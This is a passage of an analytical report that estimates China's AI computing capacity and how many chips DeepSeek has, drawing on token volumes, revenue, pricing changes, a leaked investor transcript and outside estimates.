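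The growth in official capacity is also hard to explain. It was about a million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026. Huawei's reported production plans for the full year come to about 740,000, few H200s arrived, and all the other Chinese chip makers together had shipped only about 200,000 by Zakaria's count. Some of the increase must be smuggled chips, chips that arrived earlier and took months to install, or capacity that exists only on paper.

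Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities was 71.4%. The Chinese version calls this number 上架率, the share of rack space that holds equipment, so a rack full of idle chips counts as fully occupied. Using 71.4% as the utilisation rate in the last step of the demand estimate would give 780,000 H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million.

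Estimates from outside China have risen since April. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that IFP puts the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad. The other 3.6 million is 1 million more than the official capacity for September. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. That share of the 20 million worldwide that ChinaTalk cites is about 2 million, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5% for the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Neither share independently confirms or contradicts ChinaTalk's estimate, because Zakaria took the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei numbers largely from Epoch AI.

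The official capacity figures, if they can be trusted, therefore narrow the range for chips inside China somewhat, but the number of rented chips remains as uncertain as before. The token counts don't narrow the range, because a fleet twice as large could process the same volume while being busy half as often. At DeepSeek's rate of 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour, CCID's volume for June would keep 19% of the official capacity busy, and CAICT's would keep 53% busy.

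## How many chips DeepSeek has

Shipment and customs records give a rough chip count for a whole country, but they rarely show which company received the chips. DeepSeek keeps its own count secret. It does publish its model designs, it has twice released live serving data, and the press has reported some of its finances since it began raising money in 2026. An outsider can combine these in one formula:

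chips = sum over models of (tokens per day × chip-seconds per token) ÷ (86,400 × fleet utilisation) + training chips + research chips

A day has 86,400 seconds. Uncached input tokens and output tokens take different amounts of chip time, so the sum has two entries for each model.

| Term | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Tokens per day | Traffic through one marketplace, and paid use inferred from revenue, but not free chat |
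| Share of input read from the cache | 56% on one day in February 2025, 97% in the two hours of data published in December 2026 |
| Chip-seconds per token | A minimum calculated from the design, and the same two releases |
| Fleet utilisation | Nothing |
| Pre-training | A fair estimate from activated parameters and training tokens |
| Reinforcement learning and research | Only comparisons with other developers |

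Suppose DeepSeek generates a trillion output tokens a day. At the 2025 decode rate of 0.54 ms of chip time per token, that takes 540 million chip-seconds, or about 6,300 chips running continuously. If throughput has quadrupled since then, about 1,600 chips are enough. That gain is plausible because the reported 6,800 tokens per second for V4.1-Flash on Huawei's 950DT is 3.7 times the 2025 rate.

The 0.54 ms figure already includes quiet hours, so also dividing by fleet utilisation would count the idle time twice. The example also leaves out prefill. With the February 2025 mix of input and output, the total at the old rates would be about 10,800 chips.

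### Traffic and revenue

The most direct token count comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to model providers. According to Global Times' *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China's AI commercialization?*, V4.1-Flash received 19.6 trillion tokens there in the week of 21–27 September 2026, or 2.8 trillion a day. In late July, DeepSeek's three leading models together received about 1.1 trillion a day (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). These figures leave out customers who buy directly from DeepSeek, and they may include tokens processed on other companies' chips, because the weights are open and other companies serve the models too.

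Cunningham also estimates from DeepSeek's list prices and estimated revenue that its paid services handled 3–10 trillion tokens a day in July. This excludes the free chatbot, and the figures for 2025 suggest how much that can matter. 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, cites The Information's report that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That implies 2025 revenue of about $7 million, or $19,000 a day.

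On the day in February 2025 covered by DeepSeek's published data, the service's tokens would have been worth $562,027 at R1's list prices. Someone who converted $19,000 of daily revenue into tokens at those prices would have estimated 3% of the actual traffic and about 60 chips, when the service was running on 1,814. February 2025 was an unusually busy month, so the error was probably smaller on an average day, but it would still have been very large.

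### Ten trillion tokens a day

The next table starts from the top of Cunningham's range and changes only the assumptions about traffic and chips. The agent mix combines the 97.2% cache share from December with an assumed output share of 1% of all tokens. For the 950DT, the table uses the reported speeds of 26,030 uncached input tokens and 6,800 output tokens per second.

| Assumptions for 10 trillion tokens a day | Chips |
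|---|---|
| V3 and R1, with the mix and speeds of February 2025 | 23,400 H800s |
| V4-Flash on Ascend chips, Cunningham's model | 9,400–14,500 Ascends |
| V4.1-Flash, February 2025 mix | 5,200 950DTs |
| V4.1-Flash, agent mix | 290 950DTs |
| V4-Pro, replayed coding sessions, 78 tokens per second for each user | 4,300 B300s |
| V4-Pro, same sessions, 219 tokens per second for each user | 30,300 B300s |

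The last two rows come from a SemiAnalysis benchmark, in which a B300 processed 27,113 tokens per second at the slower setting and 3,819 at the faster one. The speed at which DeepSeek serves each user can therefore change the chip count sevenfold. For V4.1-Flash, the mix of tokens changes it eighteenfold.

The estimate of 290 chips is too low to account for DeepSeek's revenue. DeepSeek reported income of 118 yuan per hour for each 950DT at off-peak prices. At that rate, 290 chips would earn about $45 million a year, but The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* gives an annualised revenue of $1 billion for September 2026. Either DeepSeek served far more than 10 trillion tokens a day, or its average traffic was much heavier than the agent mix.

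### Estimating the serving fleet from income

The income per chip also offers a shortcut that avoids counting tokens:

serving chips = revenue per hour ÷ income per chip-hour

Annualised revenue of $1 billion is about 767,000 yuan an hour. That equals the revenue from 6,500 Huawei 950DTs, or from 2,400 of the competing Nvidia chips, which earned 318 yuan an hour each. Measured by arithmetic speed, the Huawei chips are equivalent to 3,400 H100s, and the Nvidia chips to 5,500 if they were B200s.

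The revenue figure is from September and the income figures are from December, and prices and models may have differed between the two months. DeepSeek also chose which two hours to publish. It needs more chips if they are less busy on average than they were in those hours, and fewer if many customers pay peak prices, which are twice as high.

DeepSeek's pricing offers a separate check. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting on 20 May 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company sets prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) collects the main passages. Ten months of revenue at the January to July average is about 680 million yuan, or $101 million. At about $17,800 of server value per H100-equivalent, the figure implied by the Supermicro smuggling case, the hardware behind the paid service would be about 5,700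 H100-equivalents. This is close to the first result, but the price per chip is a guess, and the two calculations use different periods.

### Adding training and research

The rest of the total has to come from the earlier training estimates, which gave a minimum of 7,000 H800s for V4.1-Flash, half of them for experiments. The table's figure for the free chatbot is the whole February 2025 fleet, which also served paying customers.

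| Use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Paid service | 3,400–5,500 |
| Free chatbot | 1,800 |
| Training V4.1-Flash | 3,500 |
| Experiments | 3,500 |
| Total if every training and research chip is always busy | 12,200–14,300 |
| Total if 70% of the fleet is busy | 17,400–20,400 |
| Total if 50% of the fleet is busy | 24,400–28,600 |

According to the transcript, Liang put DeepSeek's compute at about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, presumably H100-equivalents. The total in the 70% row is close to this, but nobody outside the company knows the utilisation, and a different estimate for experiments would change the total by thousands of chips. Some chips serve users by day and train models at night, so adding the rows counts them twice.

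The calculation can rule out small fleets but not large ones. DeepSeek could not have earned this revenue while training V4.1-Flash with only 3,000 H100-equivalents, but a company with 100,000 chips could have the same revenue and training record.

### What others say DeepSeek has

In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, including 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and additional H20s. If the remaining 30,000 were all H20s, the GPUs together had the arithmetic speed of about 24,500 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 56,000. The count of 50,000 therefore overstates their training capacity by about a factor of two.

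The transcript gives a lower figure. Most of the 20,000 cards had arrived "in the last month or two", so DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents for most of the time since the SemiAnalysis estimate. Both figures might be right if High-Flyer kept many of its chips for trading, or if Liang counted only the newer ones. The workloads don't resolve the difference, since a cluster no larger than V3's could have pre-trained both V4 models.

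The transcript's reliability is doubtful. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site that published it, warned that software had transcribed and edited the text without separating the speakers, and that numbers might be wrong. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), said it had not verified the transcript. But the same report attributed a pause in DeepSeek's fundraising partly to Liang's frustration over online accounts of the remarks, so the transcript is unlikely to be pure invention. Liang may also have had reasons to choose a low figure, since chips were under export controls and the meeting was about raising money for more of them.

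One technical claim in the transcript can be checked. Liang said the largest models now activate about 800 billion parameters, and that training one would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s. At six operations per activated parameter per token, training such a model on 33 trillion tokens, as many as V4-Pro used, would take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the rate Reflection achieved on GB300s, 50,000 of them would need about 128 days, a normal length for a large run. The speaker evidently knew how to size a training cluster, even if the 800 billion figure is wrong.

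DeepSeek's spending suggests that it will have more chips by the end of 2026. 黄 reports that it spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, including rented servers, chips and other computing equipment, in the first seven months of 2026, up from 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Over those seven months, DeepSeek had a net loss of 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million, so its recorded costs were about 1.2 billion yuan, or more if it had other income. Rent is recorded as a cost immediately, while the cost of purchased equipment is spread over years. At least 9.8 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion, therefore probably went into purchases and advance payments.

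That would buy about 82,000 H100-equivalents at $17,800 each. This figure and the 20,000 from May can both be right, because DeepSeek received the money from its first funding round only in June and may have paid for chips that arrived later. Some of the money must also have gone to storage and networking, and Huawei's chips may cost more for the same computing power.

Some reports describe chips that are separate from, or only partly included in, these totals:

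- Liang reportedly said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend chips. At the conversion rates for the 950PR and 950DT, they equal 6,200 to 8,300 H100s. Huawei's 950 systems were due mostly in the second half of 2026, so these chips were probably not among the 20,000.
- An unnamed senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the export rules bar from China, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia had called an earlier report of such smuggling far-fetched, as Tom's Hardware reported, but said it follows up every tip.
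- The 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek wants for Inner Mongolia would cover only part of a gigawatt-scale site, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*. They would have four times the arithmetic speed of the fleet Liang described, but The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* (2026) notes that no existing inventory could supply a site of this size.

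V4's FP4 weights suit Blackwell chips, but Huawei's 950 series also computes in FP4, so the model's design doesn't help to judge the Blackwell claim.

Most of this evidence fits a fleet of 20,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. By December the fleet could have been two or three times larger if the chips DeepSeek paid for arrived.

### Prices, rerouting and postponed work

A shortage of chips might show in DeepSeek's pricing. On 16 August 2026 it raised its prices and began charging twice as much during busy hours as during quiet ones. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises peak prices of flagship AI models* (2026) gives the rates per million output tokens.

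| | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

DeepSeek said the twofold price difference between busy and quiet hours was meant "to allocate resources more reasonably". Any service that has to buy enough hardware for its busiest hour has reason to charge more then, even if it has plenty of chips, so the difference is evidence of little beyond uneven demand.

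The off-peak rate is more informative because it also rose, by a factor of 2.3 or more. If the chips were idle at night, a shortage would give DeepSeek no reason to charge more then. Either the chips were busy around the clock, perhaps with training, or, as Bloomberg's reporters interpreted the change, DeepSeek wanted more income before its planned stock-market listing. The transcript does support the idea that DeepSeek uses price to limit demand. Liang reportedly said that the company once launched a model at a high price because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter of that.

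On 10 September DeepSeek announced lower prices for V4.1-Flash and said that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to the new model until V4.1-Pro was ready. By the formulas used earlier, an output token at a context of 98,000 tokens takes 137 billion FP8-equivalent operations with V4-Pro and 40 billion with V4.1-Flash. For an input token, the arithmetic on activated parameters falls from 98 billion operations to 16 billion. Each request that moves therefore needs between two-thirds and five-sixths less arithmetic.

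A company short of chips would want to replace V4-Pro with the new model, but so would one with spare chips, as long as the new model was better and cheaper. DeepSeek gave those two reasons and also said the new model was faster. The four days' notice suggests some urgency. V4-Pro's base model was also clearly better at recalling facts, so the switch left some customers with a worse model for their purpose. Keeping V4-Pro available for them would have meant reserving about 800 GB of fast memory per copy for a shrinking number of users, which any provider would try to avoid.

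Reports of postponed work are more direct evidence, though they rely on anonymous insiders. According to the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in an account translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek postponed training for multimodal generation mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. 36Kr attributes V4's delay to a serious training failure in mid-2025, the move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, and disagreements within the company. None of these is itself a chip shortage, although export controls are the likely reason for the move to Huawei.

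Liang gave investors a different reason for leaving out video generation, which is that it doesn't make models more intelligent. Both explanations can be true, since a company with few chips has to be stricter about its priorities. Cash was probably the tighter limit on buying chips until the June funding round. After that, if the transcript is right, supply was the tighter limit, because Liang wanted to buy as many cards as he could get at a reasonable price and ideally spend the money within six months.

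### Does efficiency make up for the missing chips?

DeepSeek's supporters argue that its efficiency lets it act as if it had many more chips, and the serving figures are the best evidence for this. By the estimates above, serving ten trillion tokens a day takes 23,400 H800s with V3, but 5,200 950DTs, equal to about 2,700 H100s, with V4.1-Flash. If the reported speeds are right, DeepSeek gets nearly nine times as many tokens from the same arithmetic capacity as it did 19 months earlier. Liang also claimed that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have serving costs several times higher, and that low costs allow DeepSeek to train larger models.

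In training, DeepSeek's efficiency gains are much smaller than its compute gap. Liang put DeepSeek's compute at a twentieth of what American developers have, so to make up the difference with better methods, it would need to get 20 times as much from each operation as they do. At the pace Epoch AI estimated for such gains, its methods would have to be almost three years ahead of theirs. By DeepSeek's own comparison, the gain from V4 to V4.1-Flash was 2.2-fold. DeepSeek also admits to being behind. According to ChinaTalk, its V4 report puts the lag at 3 to 6 months, while Liang's estimates to investors ranged from 6 months to two years.

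Model size is also a limit. At V3's training rate, 20,000 H100s would take 17 days to complete a run like V4-Pro's. They would take about 280 days to train a model that activates 800 billion parameters per token, and no chips would be free for other work.

Sceptics add that DeepSeek publishes its methods, so a rival with 20 times as many chips can adopt them and remain 20 times ahead in effective compute. Ideas have certainly spread among open developers, and Kimi K3 borrows from both DeepSeek and Nvidia. It is hard to tell whether the leading American companies have gained from DeepSeek's papers, because they don't publish their designs. They may already have had equivalent methods.

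This argument is weaker when a method suits one developer's circumstances. A compressed cache helps anyone who serves long contexts, but it helps a company with ample memory less. Commercial rivals seem to have a reason to cut their costs, because they say they are short of chips and could use compute saved in serving for training. Liang believes they have little reason to do so, since lower costs would mean lower prices.

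The physical gap is not closing quickly either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A training run of the same size also takes far more chip-days on Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that China's Meituan used about 10^25 FLOP to train LongCat 2.0, about as much as V4-Pro took, and that this needed 1.7 million chip-days. V4-Pro took 8.2 million H800-hours, or about 340,000 chip-days, a fifth as many.

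The third argument is that cheaper tokens bring in more users, who fill the chips again. V4.1-Flash's OpenRouter traffic grew by 24% in the week of 21–27 September, shortly after DeepSeek lowered its prices. But the model was also new and better, and Liang told investors that demand at DeepSeek's price level hardly responds to price.

The August price rise tested that. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Liang told investors customers had stayed even though prices rose 2.3 to 4.5 times. Revenue figures make this less certain. Annualised revenue roughly doubled, from under $500 million to $1 billion. If the mix of models, hours and cached tokens did not change, doubled revenue at those higher prices means that paid use fell to between 44% and 87% of its earlier level. Customers may have moved work to off-peak hours, used the cheaper model or gone to other providers of the same open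 weights. Because the starting revenue was reported only as "under" $500 million, the fall may also have been smaller.

Price therefore had some effect on demand, but probably less than new uses such as agents, which became practical partly because the cache shrank. Even if demand for paid tokens stopped growing, DeepSeek would still be short of chips, because it would use any chips no longer needed for serving to do larger training runs.
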